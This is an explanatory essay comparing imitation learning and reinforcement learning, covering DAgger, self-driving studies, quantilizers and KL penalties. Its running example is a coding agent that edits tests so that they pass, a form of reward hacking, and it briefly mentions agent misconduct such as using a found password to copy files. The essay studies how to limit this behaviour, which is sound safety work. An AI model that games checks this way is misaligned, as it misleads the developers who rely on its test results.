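Ross and colleagues proposed a method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), that provides the missing practice:

1. An expert performs the task, and developers train a first policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. That policy performs the task itself, and the developers record every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken there.
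4. The developers add the labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new policy, and at the end they keep whichever policy performed best in validation tests.

The expert can also control some of the steps in early rounds, because the first policies make mistakes that lead to situations better policies would never reach. Ross and colleagues prove that, given enough data and a suitable learning algorithm, about uT rounds are sufficient to produce a policy whose extra cost is close to uTε. Here ε is the lowest average error rate that any policy of the chosen type could achieve on the situations collected.

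Researchers tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. When it did, the game put it back in the middle of the track. A person demonstrated the steering, and a very simple policy learned to choose a steering angle five times a second from a small, coarse image of the screen. Each round of training added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

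With ordinary cloning, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps the person demonstrated, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which randomly mixed policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

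Ross and colleagues found a similar problem in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get away from one after walking right up to it. The cloned player sometimes got stuck in that position, and more demonstrations didn't help here either. Demonstrations from an expert this good contain almost no examples of recovering from a mistake, so choosing demonstrations for their quality may make an imitator more fragile.

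DAgger helped much less in a third test, which involved reading handwritten words one letter at a time, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Each prediction used the letter predicted before it, but most of the input was an image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes couldn't change. Compounding errors matter most when a system's actions determine much of its next input, as they do for a car or a coding agent.

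### Using reward in place of the expert

DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action for every situation the learner reaches. Foster and colleagues note that access to such an expert is often expensive or impossible. Reinforcement learning also trains the learner on the situations it reaches, but needs only a way to score what happens.

Suppose a kart drifts to the edge of the track 100 times during practice. It steers back 40 times. The other 60 times it carries on, falls and loses a point. The average outcome from this position is −0.6, so steering back does 0.6 better than average and carrying on does 0.4 worse. The policy gradient therefore makes steering back more likely the next time the kart is there. The system learns to recover without being shown how, because it first steered back by chance.

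Learning from reward is slower than asking an expert, because the system needs many attempts to tell good actions from bad ones by their scores. Many of these attempts fail, so developers usually train driving policies in simulation. But reward accounts for the consequences of a mistake. Behavioural cloning penalises a steering error equally whether the car is on an empty road or beside a cyclist, whereas a penalty for collisions makes the error beside the cyclist count far more.

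### Adding reward to human driving data

Road driving is a good test of these ideas because human demonstrations are plentiful and serious mistakes are easy to identify. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses recorded driving from the self-driving car company Waymo to compare imitation, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two. The data covered more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second segments. A separate model rated each segment by how likely Waymo's planning software was to have a collision or near miss in it.

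The reward only penalised a policy for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The combined method added this reward to the behavioural cloning objective, so the policy could learn traffic rules and ordinary manners from people and rely mainly on the reward where human examples were scarce. Lu and colleagues also tested MGAIL, which practises in simulation without a safety reward and aims to match the situations and actions in the human data.

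The table shows how often each policy collided with something or left the road after training on the hardest 10% of segments. The last column gives the distance each policy covered along the route as a share of the human driver's, across all test segments.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
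| Imitation with practice (MGAIL) | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed less than half as often as cloning. MGAIL achieved about half of that improvement without any reward, by practising on its own trajectories. Over all segments, MGAIL did slightly better than the combined method, and reinforcement learning alone did worst. This fits the view that reward helps most in rare and dangerous situations, and that human data is hard to improve on in ordinary ones.

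The combined method's advantage on the hardest segments is less certain than the percentages suggest, because the test included only about 1,200 of these segments and the method had roughly 20 fewer failures than MGAIL. It also covered less distance, so more timid driving may explain part of the difference. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress restored much of the distance without greatly increasing failures, while a large one made the driving worse.

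In addition, the other road users in the simulation replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures from each method. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, another vehicle drove into the policy's vehicle after it had left the recorded path. A real driver might have braked in some of those cases. But 7 of the combined policy's failures came from moving into a lane where it shouldn't have been, and none of MGAIL's 40 did.

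Reinforcement learning alone also produced driving that people would find unpleasant, with more swerving and abrupt acceleration. The combined policy's steering and acceleration looked much more like those in the human recordings.

### Learning to drive without human data

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human driving data in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. At Apple, they built a fast simulator called Gigaflow and used self-play, in which the same policy controls every road user and learns from all their experiences. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

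Each simulated world put up to 150 road users at random positions, facing random directions, and gave them destinations. The reward encouraged them to arrive, avoid collisions, stay in lane, obey signals and drive smoothly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues weighted these goals differently for each road user, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. The policy's inputs didn't show which type of driver it was dealing with, so it had to learn to cope with all of them, including in situations that are very rare in recordings of human driving.

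Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, with no further training, on three standard driving benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax), and it beat the best previous system on each. On Waymax, which uses recorded Waymo traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They reviewed these collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scenario began with two road users already overlapping. The researchers were judging their own system, but they published videos of every reported infraction. In long simulated drives, the policy averaged 17.5 years between incidents.

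The result supports the claim that practice can produce robust driving without demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that human-like driving emerges from practice alone. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the driving as realistic compared with human references, but they had built in some human conventions by rewarding staying in lane and obeying signals. The simulated pedestrians were also not very human. *SHRED* (2026), a more recent self-play project, reports that Gigaflow used the same bicycle model to move pedestrians, cyclists and cars.

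The result has been difficult to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained using ideas from Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The researchers hope to use them on real roads there. The policies nearly always turned from the correct lane and got through test intersections without collisions. But they performed worse than Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax, ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other vehicles cooperating.

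#### How human-like the driving was

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested what self-play produces when the reward includes almost no human conventions, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Their policies gained a point for reaching a destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. They trained one version by self-play alone. For the other, they first cloned a policy from 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the self-play policy for diverging from it. The penalty was the KL divergence with the cloned policy as the first argument, which is large when the self-play policy rarely takes actions that the cloned policy often takes. Both versions had about 63 years of simulated experience.

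The comparison was SMART, a leading imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving and then fine-tuned in simulation. All three drove through 10,000 new scenarios in which the other road users replayed recorded human movements. The realism score measures how closely the driving matches the statistics of real traffic.

| Policy | Human data | All collisions | Collisions at fault | Realism score |
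|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Self-play kept close to a human policy | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 0.755 |

The most human-like policy was not the safest, so resemblance to human driving is a poor guide to safety. But self-play alone caused more collisions than imitation did, even though fewer vehicles collided overall. Practice with such a simple reward was not enough to outperform imitation on collisions caused, which is the most important measure.

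Self-play alone also led to aggressive driving. The policy went very fast, squeezed through narrow gaps and finished its journeys in an average of 38 time steps, compared with 64 for the version kept close to human driving. Of the collisions it caused, 23% involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, the level at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with 2% for a policy kept close to human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that standard reinforcement learning favours reaching the goal as soon as possible, whereas people usually want to arrive on time.

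*SPACeR* (2025), which also keeps self-play close to a model of human driving, describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. *TerraZero* (2026) instead criticises one such method for tying a policy to recorded driving when it could explore beyond it. The results in the table support using some human data, at least when the reward is simple. However, they come from simulation, and the at-fault collision rate of the policies kept close to human driving rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% on the 200 most difficult interactive scenarios.

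#### Practice with unfamiliar drivers

Reinforcement learning has a problem similar to the imitator's, because practice covers only the situations that arise in training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that driving policies trained with a simple reward almost never collided with copies of themselves. They did worse in traffic controlled by a standard set of hand-written driving rules, and training for up to 100 billion steps didn't close the gap. According to the paper, Gigaflow largely solved this problem by using varied rewards, but it needed a very long training run.

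Cornelisse and colleagues found a similar effect in the other direction. Policies trained only among replayed human traffic caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenarios with such traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of the same policy controlled all the vehicles. However, *DriveZero* (2026) found that self-play had no consistent advantage on six sets of tests over training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic. The important factor seems to be how varied the other drivers are, and copies of one policy can provide that variety only if developers make them behave differently.

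### Brittleness as a safety failure

An imitator of careful people may not be careful in an unfamiliar situation. A careful driver who doesn't understand what is happening slows down, leaves more room and looks for somewhere to stop. But an imitator learns caution only as the actions people took in particular situations. In a situation unlike any of those, its network still produces an action, which depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Lu and colleagues warn that an imitation policy may "respond unpredictably" in unusual or dangerous situations because it was never explicitly trained on which responses are risky.

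If this is right, brittleness is a safety problem as well as a limit on performance. The argument for imitation is that people can anticipate what the system will do, because it does what they would do. This no longer holds once the system's own errors have carried it into situations the demonstrations did not cover, which becomes more likely as tasks get longer. In Super Tux Kart, the expert demonstrated lap after lap of good driving, but the cloned kart still kept falling off the track, and its behaviour at the edge did not resemble the expert's.

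Making the system stop and ask for help whenever it is unsure works only if it can recognise unfamiliar situations and stopping is safe. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the policy trained by reinforcement learning alone slowed down in an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind. An action that is cautious in most situations can be dangerous in a few, and the system has to know something about the situation to tell which it is in.

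The argument about compounding errors applies most directly to accidents. A confused system can crash a car or delete a company's files, but it is unlikely to seize power by accident. The argument therefore weakens the general claim that imitators are safe more than it weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument about human extinction. A supporter of imitation could also accept that errors compound and still prefer a brittle system to one that competently pursues a flawed reward, because people are more likely to notice and stop the brittle one.

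The argument also supports practice more strongly than reward. With DAgger, the kart learned to recover using only an expert's labels, and training with MGAIL, which included practice but no safety reward, reduced failures on difficult roads. Reward becomes more important when nobody can supply the labels. If a coding agent has run 300 commands and left a project in a state no programmer has seen before, an expert may need hours to work out the right next command. Running the tests takes seconds, so reinforcement learning is the faster way to teach the agent to recover, even though the tests are only a proxy.

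## The case for optimising while staying close to human behaviour

Rewarding a coding agent for passing tests helps mostly by making the agent favour things people already do often. In the example of the failing test suite, the agent improves by always trying to fix the bug, which people do 70% of the time. The harm comes from editing the tests, which people do once in a thousand tasks. Training that let the agent favour the better of people's common actions, but could not make a rare one habitual, would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

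Developers can take a middle position between imitation and reinforcement learning by starting with a base policy they trust and optimising the proxy reward within a limit on how far the new policy may move from it. The quantilizer, which exists mostly in theory, caps how much more likely any action can become than it was under the base policy. Developers of language models have for years used a different limit, the KL penalty, which reduces the reward according to the new policy's average divergence from the base policy.

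### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the actions the base policy would take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market and includes nothing about avoiding a crash. People who trade shares rarely try to crash the market, so a system that chooses among the better human strategies would rarely try to either.

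The procedure has four steps:

1. List the available actions from the highest proxy reward to the lowest.
2. Go down the list, adding up the base policy's probabilities until they reach q. If the last action would take the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Discard everything below that point and divide what remains by q, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Draw one action at random from the result.

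With q = 0.1 in the coding example, editing the tests comes first and contributes 0.001, and fixing the bug fills the remaining 0.099. Dividing by 0.1 gives the agent a 1% chance of editing the tests, a 99% chance of trying to fix the bug, and no chance of asking for help.

Write π₀(a) for the base policy's probability of taking action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. (The definition of KL divergence above called the base policy β, but papers on KL penalties use that letter for the strength of the penalty.) Then for every action

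Q(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q.

Step 2 keeps at most an action's full base probability, and step 3 divides the result by q, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy.

This cap also limits harm. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does and the proxy reward misses, and suppose that h(a) is never negative. Then

expected harm of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ [π₀(a) / q] h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy.

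A 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times as much expected harm as the base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. The designers only need to know that the base policy does little harm on average, not which actions are harmful or how harmful they are.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee earns a higher proxy reward. Carey (2019) sets out the argument in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. If a policy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does, all the harm might lie in that one action, and the policy would then exceed the limit on harm. A guarantee against every possible harm therefore requires capping each action's probability at 1/q times its probability under the base policy. Within those caps, a policy earns the most proxy reward by giving the highest-scoring actions as much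 probability as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

#### Choosing q

As Carey points out, imitation and optimisation are the two extremes of quantilization. With q = 1, the quantilizer discards nothing, so it is the same as the base policy. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose only the highest-scoring action that the base policy ever takes. In the coding example, it already reaches this extreme at q = 0.001, because every action in the top slice edits the tests.

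To choose q sensibly, designers need some idea of how much harm the base policy does. Suppose each case of editing the tests causes 10 units of hidden harm, measured on the same scale as the proxy reward, so that people cause an average of 0.01 units per task.

| q | Average proxy reward | Average hidden harm | Reward minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.421 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.601 | 0.014 | 0.59 |
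| 0.1 | 0.604 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.640 | 1 | −0.36 |

The best setting is about 0.7, which is just low enough that the agent attempts a fix instead of asking for help. Lowering it further increases the proxy reward almost entirely by making the agent edit more tests. The result depends on the invented numbers, but it fits the general case for this approach, which is that a little optimisation can capture most of the gain when the base policy already takes good actions often.

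The harm limit is most reassuring for things that people never do. If the base policy gives an action zero probability, the quantilizer does too, whatever q is. Cohen and Hutter's argument that a good imitator won't wipe out humanity would therefore also apply to a quantilizer built on that imitator, though weakened by a factor of 1/q. This assumes that the base policy behaves like people, which a learned model may not do in unfamiliar situations.

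Taylor presents quantilizers as a precise version of satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. One objection to satisficing is that building a powerful maximiser to do the job would be good enough. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid doing this if such an action would be bizarre under its base policy. That seems right for most human behaviour so far, but it depends on whom the base policy copies. If it copies programmers who routinely hand their work to AI agents trained to pass tests, delegating to a maximiser is one of the quantilizer's ordinary options.

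#### Hidden benefits

The proof assumed that the proxy reward misses only harms. In practice, a proxy also misses benefits, and Carey shows that these missed benefits can undo the guarantee. In the coding example, asking for help earns no proxy reward, so the 0.1-quantilizer stops doing it. Suppose that asking for help has a hidden benefit of 1, perhaps because a colleague learns about a serious fault. Imitation is then worth 0.71 per task, because people often ask for help. The 0.1-quantilizer is still worth 0.50, and even the quantilizer with q = 0.7 is worth only 0.59.

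Carey describes how the best method depends on what the proxy might be missing:

- If hidden harms can be of any size but hidden benefits can't exceed some limit, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. The guarantee gets weaker as that limit rises. With q = 0.1, allowing for hidden benefits of up to 1 lowers the guaranteed result by 9.
- If hidden benefits can be of any size but hidden harms can't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimisation.
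- If both can be of any size, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Every other policy takes some actions less often than people do, and those might be the ones whose benefits made up for the harm people did elsewhere.

Taylor had noticed a related weakness. According to MIRI, quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. For example, a surgeon's ordinary actions both save and endanger lives, and the average result is good only because the benefits outweigh the harms. A quantilizer that selects for something else, such as short operations, might keep the dangers and lose some of the benefits.

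The case for quantilizers is therefore strongest for narrow tasks in which the worst outcomes are much worse than the best ones are good. Fixing a bug is usually like this, because a repair can only do so much good but a careless command can delete a company's data. Running the company is not. (In Carey's own small experiments, quantilizers gamed the proxy less than reinforcement learning did, but they mostly failed to improve on imitation.)

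### Choosing whole plans

A quantilizer's guarantee applies to each choice it makes. If it chooses a whole plan for a task, the guarantee covers the whole task. If it chooses one action at a time, the guarantee covers each action separately, and the factors multiply across the sequence. With q = 0.1, each action can become up to ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of five actions can become up to 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely.

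Suppose five tests fail because the program's results fall slightly outside the range each test allows. The agent can look for the cause of each failure or widen the range. People widen the range one time in ten, sometimes for good reasons. They decide separately about each test, so they widen all five ranges once in 100,000 tasks. If widening the range scores best, it makes up exactly the top tenth of the options at each step, and a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses step by step will widen all five on every task. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses between whole plans will do so at most once in 10,000 tasks.

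Choosing step by step does less damage when the harms are separate. If each widened range did its own small harm, and the five decisions didn't affect one another, the total harm would still be at most ten times what people cause. The damage can be worse when the harm comes from a combination of steps. Five widened ranges can leave part of the program without any working tests, even though each may be reasonable alone. Serious misconduct by a coding agent would probably also take a combination of steps, such as finding a password, logging in with it and copying files, each of which programmers often take for innocent reasons.

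Designers could have the system choose step by step, with q large enough to keep the product of the factors acceptable. To stay within a factor of ten over five steps, they would need q = 0.63 at each step. For a coding agent that runs 300 commands, they would need q = 0.992, which discards only the worst 0.8% of the options at each command. A guarantee that holds for any combination of commands therefore leaves little room to improve each decision.

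Choosing between whole plans is simple in principle. The developers draw a thousand complete plans from the base policy, score them, keep the best hundred and pick one of those at random. A simpler method is to draw ten plans and use the best. This has the same cap, because a plan can't be chosen unless it is among the ten, and the chance of that is at most ten times its base probability. In the coding example, a system that uses the best of ten options drawn from the base policy edits the tests 1% of the time, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer.

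Drawing many samples takes little compute when each plan is a short answer to a question. It takes far more when each plan is a day's work by a coding agent, and some plans can't be scored without carrying them out. Developers would rather train a single network to produce the right choices directly, but there is no established way to do this. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem, and LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

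### The KL penalty

The limit that developers do use is easier to train with. Instead of capping each action, they subtract a penalty for divergence from the reward, so the objective becomes

maximise E[ r(x) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where x comes from π.

Here x can be a single action, a complete answer or a whole plan, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the base policy, even when moving away would earn more reward. During training, developers subtract β × ln [π(x) / π₀(x)] from the reward for each x the policy produces. If the policy now produces x less often than the base policy would, the logarithm is negative, so subtracting it increases the reward.

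This objective has an exact solution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

The best policy multiplies each base probability by the exponential of the reward divided by β. It then divides by Z, the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes three steps:

1. Write out the KL divergence. The objective becomes the average, under π, of r(x) − β ln [π(x) / π₀(x)].
2. Rearrange the formula for π* to get r(x) = β ln [π*(x) / π₀(x)] + β ln Z, and substitute this for the reward. The terms in π₀ cancel, and the objective becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).
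3. The term β ln Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. It is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is highest when π is π*.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the complete trajectories of an agent.

In the failing-tests example, people edit the tests once for every 700 times they try to fix the bug, and editing earns 0.4 more reward. The penalised policy multiplies the ratio of edits to attempted fixes by exp(0.4/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is e⁴, or about 55, so the agent makes about one edit for every 13 attempted fixes and edits the tests on 7% of tasks. With β = 0.05, the factor is e⁸, or about 3,000, so the agent makes about four edits for every attempted fix and edits the tests on 81% of tasks.

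The policy settles at these points because the penalty changes the reward for each action. At the start of training there is no penalty, and editing earns 1 while fixing earns 0.6, so the agent learns to edit more. With β = 0.1, by the time the agent edits on 7% of tasks, it does so 72 times as often as the base policy. The penalty is then 0.1 × ln 72, or 0.43, which reduces the reward for editing to 0.57. A small penalty also lowers the reward for fixing to 0.57, and asking for help, now very rare, earns a bonus of 0.57. All three actions then have the same penalised reward, so training stops changing the policy.

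The penalty has to include the policy's own probabilities for this to work. Suppose developers instead chose the single action with the best combination of reward and human frequency, r(a) + λ ln π₀(a), where λ sets the weight on frequency. In the example, the agent would always fix the bug if λ were above 0.061 and always edit the tests if it were below. Carey warns that methods which settle on one action in this way can do unlimited harm when the range of actions is continuous, because each action then has a base probability of zero and the demonstrations put no limit on how harmful it might be.

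#### How the penalty came into language models

Developers adopted the KL penalty to prevent more than reward hacking. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, emphasise another problem, which they call distribution collapse. A language model trained only to maximise reward will eventually produce only the highest-scoring text. This would happen even if the reward were perfect, because the objective gives no credit for variety. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward made the output more repetitive or less fluent.

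Natasha Jaques and colleagues used the penalised objective in 2017, calling it conservative fine-tuning, and again in 2019, calling it KL-control. Also in 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues combined it with a reward model trained on human comparisons. This became the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback that later projects copied, including Nisan Stiennon and colleagues' text-summarising models in 2020 and OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

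Developers can also limit divergence without an explicit penalty, by measuring the KL divergence during training and stopping when it reaches a chosen budget. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that adding a penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. It adds that the usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, already has a term that limits how far the policy moves at each step.

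#### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by how well that possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the results. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is the best way to understand the KL penalty. The base policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence supplied by the reward, and the penalised policy is the updated belief. On this view, fine-tuning starts from what a person might write and adjusts it towards what scores well, rather than searching for the best possible answer.

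Korbak and colleagues support this view by separating the two parts of the objective. Maximising reward without a penalty makes the model's output degenerate, but generative distributional control, which moves a model towards a target distribution without maximising a reward, gets results comparable to those of penalised training. They conclude that the penalised method works because it moves the model towards a sensible target, not because it maximises reward. They acknowledge that their account is preliminary and gives developers little help in choosing settings. It also doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in one large experiment.

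This argument explains why penalised models stay fluent and varied. It is less convincing as a reason to think them safe, because the calculation assumes that a high score is reliable evidence of what the designers want. When the agent earns 1 by editing the tests, that assumption is false, and Bayes' rule does not correct the error. Choosing β means deciding how far to trust the proxy. With β = 0.05, the developers in effect claim that the scores favour editing over fixing by 3,000 to 1, which outweighs the 700 to 1 against it in human behaviour.

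The Bayesian view does help developers diagnose a failure. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the right one. An agent that edits the tests on 81% of tasks may have reached its target exactly, in which case better training algorithms won't help and the developers have to change the reward, β or the base policy. If they can reliably detect edited tests, they can instead choose a target that gives those attempts zero probability and keeps the original relative probabilities of all the others. Discarding the detected attempts would achieve this without further training.

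### Comparing the two limits

The table shows what the agent would do under each method, again assuming that editing the tests causes a hidden harm of 10 each time and that asking for help has no hidden benefit.

| Method | Fixes the bug | Asks for help | Edits the tests | Average proxy reward | Reward minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.421 | 0.41 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.604 | 0.50 |
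| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 96.9% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.592 | 0.49 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 92.7% | 0.1% | 7.2% | 0.628 | −0.09 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 19.0% | under 0.1% | 81.0% | 0.924 | −7.2 |
| Pure reward maximisation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | −9 |

With β = 0.2, the KL penalty does almost as well as the quantilizer, so a well-chosen penalty can work here. But the quantilizer is much less sensitive to a bad choice of parameter. Halving q from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the rate of editing, from 1% to 2%. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises it from 7% to 81%, because halving β squares the factor exp(r/β) that multiplies each base probability.

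How well a KL penalty limits a hack also depends on how highly the hack scores, whereas a quantilizer uses only the order of the scores. If a fault in the scoring program gives edited tests a reward of 2 instead of 1, the 0.1-quantilizer still edits the tests 1% of the time, because editing already ranked at the top. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the rate rises from 7% to 99.9%. To choose a safe β, developers therefore need to know roughly how much reward the worst hack could earn, and they seldom know this about a hack they haven't discovered.

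These differences arise because the quantilizer caps how many times more likely each action can become, while the KL divergence averages the logarithms of those ratios. A 0.1-quantilizer can't diverge from its base policy by more than ln 10, or 2.3 nats, because no action becomes more than ten times as likely. But a policy with a KL budget of 2.3 nats can exceed that tenfold cap. It could edit the tests on about 40% of tasks, or take an action that people take once in a million tasks and do it on one task in five. That action would be 200,000 times as common as before, but the logarithm of 200,000 is only about 12, and it gets a weight of only one fifth in the average.

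If the reward has a fixed range, a KL penalty limits how much more likely any action can become. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy can't make any action more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the base policy. With β = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000, which is too high to be very reassuring. To guarantee a limit of ten, developers would need β = 0.43, and the agent's average proxy reward would be 0.54, compared with 0.60 for the quantilizer with the same guarantee.

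Both methods are safer when honest work can score as well as a hack. In the example, the agent has to choose between fixing the bug and editing the tests before it knows whether its fix will pass. Suppose instead that it could try its fixes and submit only one that passes. People produce a passing fix on 42% of tasks and edit the tests on 0.1%. Since a passing fix and a test edit would both earn 1, neither method would favour editing, and the agent would edit the tests about 0.24% of the time with either the 0.1-quantilizer or a KL penalty of β = 0.1.

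On much harder bugs, people might find a passing fix on only one task in a thousand and edit the tests just as often. The 0.1-quantilizer would then edit the tests on 1% of tasks, find a passing fix on another 1% and fail on the rest. With β = 0.1, the KL-penalised agent would pass the tests on 98% of tasks, but half of those passes would come from editing the tests.

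## When imitation errors grow and what stops them

Brittleness is a reason to avoid imitation only if errors compound as fast as the classical T²ε limit allows, and a reason to prefer reward only if nothing else stops them. Recent theory suggests that the danger is smaller than researchers had thought when a system chooses between separate options, such as words, but larger when its actions vary continuously, as in steering.

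### When cloning avoids the growth

The T²ε calculation can count the same failure many times. Suppose developers check a cloned policy against 1,000 recorded tasks of 100 steps each, and the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given situation. The policy would choose wrongly in only 10 tasks, but at 50 steps in each. That makes 500 wrong choices in 100,000, so ε is 0.005 and T²ε is 50. When the policy runs by itself, it acts as the demonstrator would until its first wrong choice, so it leaves the demonstrated path on only about 1% of tasks. Even if each of those tasks incurs the maximum cost of 100, the average extra cost per task is 1.

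Foster and colleagues analyse whole trajectories. They show that the chance of the learner and the demonstrator disagreeing anywhere in a task is the same whichever of them is acting. Their approach removes the extra factor of T that the older step-by-step error count included to allow for unfamiliar situations.

The usual cloning objective suits this analysis. The logarithms of the action probabilities along a trajectory add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so training fits complete trajectories as well as single decisions. If the learner has n demonstrations and chooses between N possible policies, its extra cost is at most

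8R × ln(2N/δ) / n.

Here R is the highest possible total cost of a task, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear. If only the final result matters, as when a coding agent's tests pass or fail, R is 1, and a longer task needs no more demonstrations as long as N stays the same. If every step can cost up to 1, R equals T and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. Researchers had thought this rate required a method like DAgger.

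The guarantee requires one of the possible policies to match the demonstrator exactly. If even the best of them errs at some fixed rate per step, more data won't help and the T²ε limit returns. The policy also has to share its parameters across all the steps, as the networks behind language models do. A learner with a separate rule for each step must learn T rules, and the gap between its performance and the demonstrator's can again grow with T².

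The demonstrator has to be consistent too. When the demonstrator's choices vary, as people's do, the gap between the learner's performance and the demonstrator's may shrink only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the gap takes four times as many. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed then grows with T², even for methods that can question the demonstrator.

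Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning expert neural networks that had learned simulated walking and an Atari game through reinforcement learning. Making the tasks longer did not significantly widen the gap between clone and expert. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the gap grew with length, apparently because longer sequences require a more complex policy. In every test the clone had the same architecture as the expert, so it was capable of matching the expert exactly. Developers can't be sure that a clone has this capability when the expert is a person.

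Foster and colleagues also prove that, when the learner can represent the demonstrator, no method of questioning the expert beats cloning on every type of problem. That condition probably didn't hold in the Super Tux Kart experiment, in which DAgger worked and cloning failed. The kart's policy was very simple and received only a coarse image, so it was unlikely to reproduce the person's steering from any number of laps. The steering angle also varied continuously, which creates a separate problem.

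### Continuous actions

A language model picks each token from a finite list, so it can choose exactly what the demonstrator would have chosen. A learned steering policy chooses from a continuous range, so it will nearly always be slightly off, turning the wheel by 3.2001 degrees, for example, when the driver turns it by 3.2. Foster and colleagues measure error by how much the policy's and the driver's distributions of trajectories overlap. Even a tiny difference in angle counts as a different action, so they would treat this policy as completely wrong even though it steers almost perfectly. Simchowitz and colleagues trace the difference between the two sets of results to the assumption that a learner can match an expert by this measure, which is feasible when actions are discrete but not when a consistent expert chooses from a continuous range.

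A continuous learner therefore always makes small errors, and the danger is that they grow. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems that look safe in this respect, because any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. They prove that a smooth, consistent imitator's error when it acts can still exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

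The proof involves two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps their own world stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which world the learner is in. Whichever expert the learner copies, it may be in the world where that behaviour amplifies small errors. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds, but it would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of one such system, random actions caused larger errors than the learned policies at first but smaller ones in the end, because the random errors did not build up.

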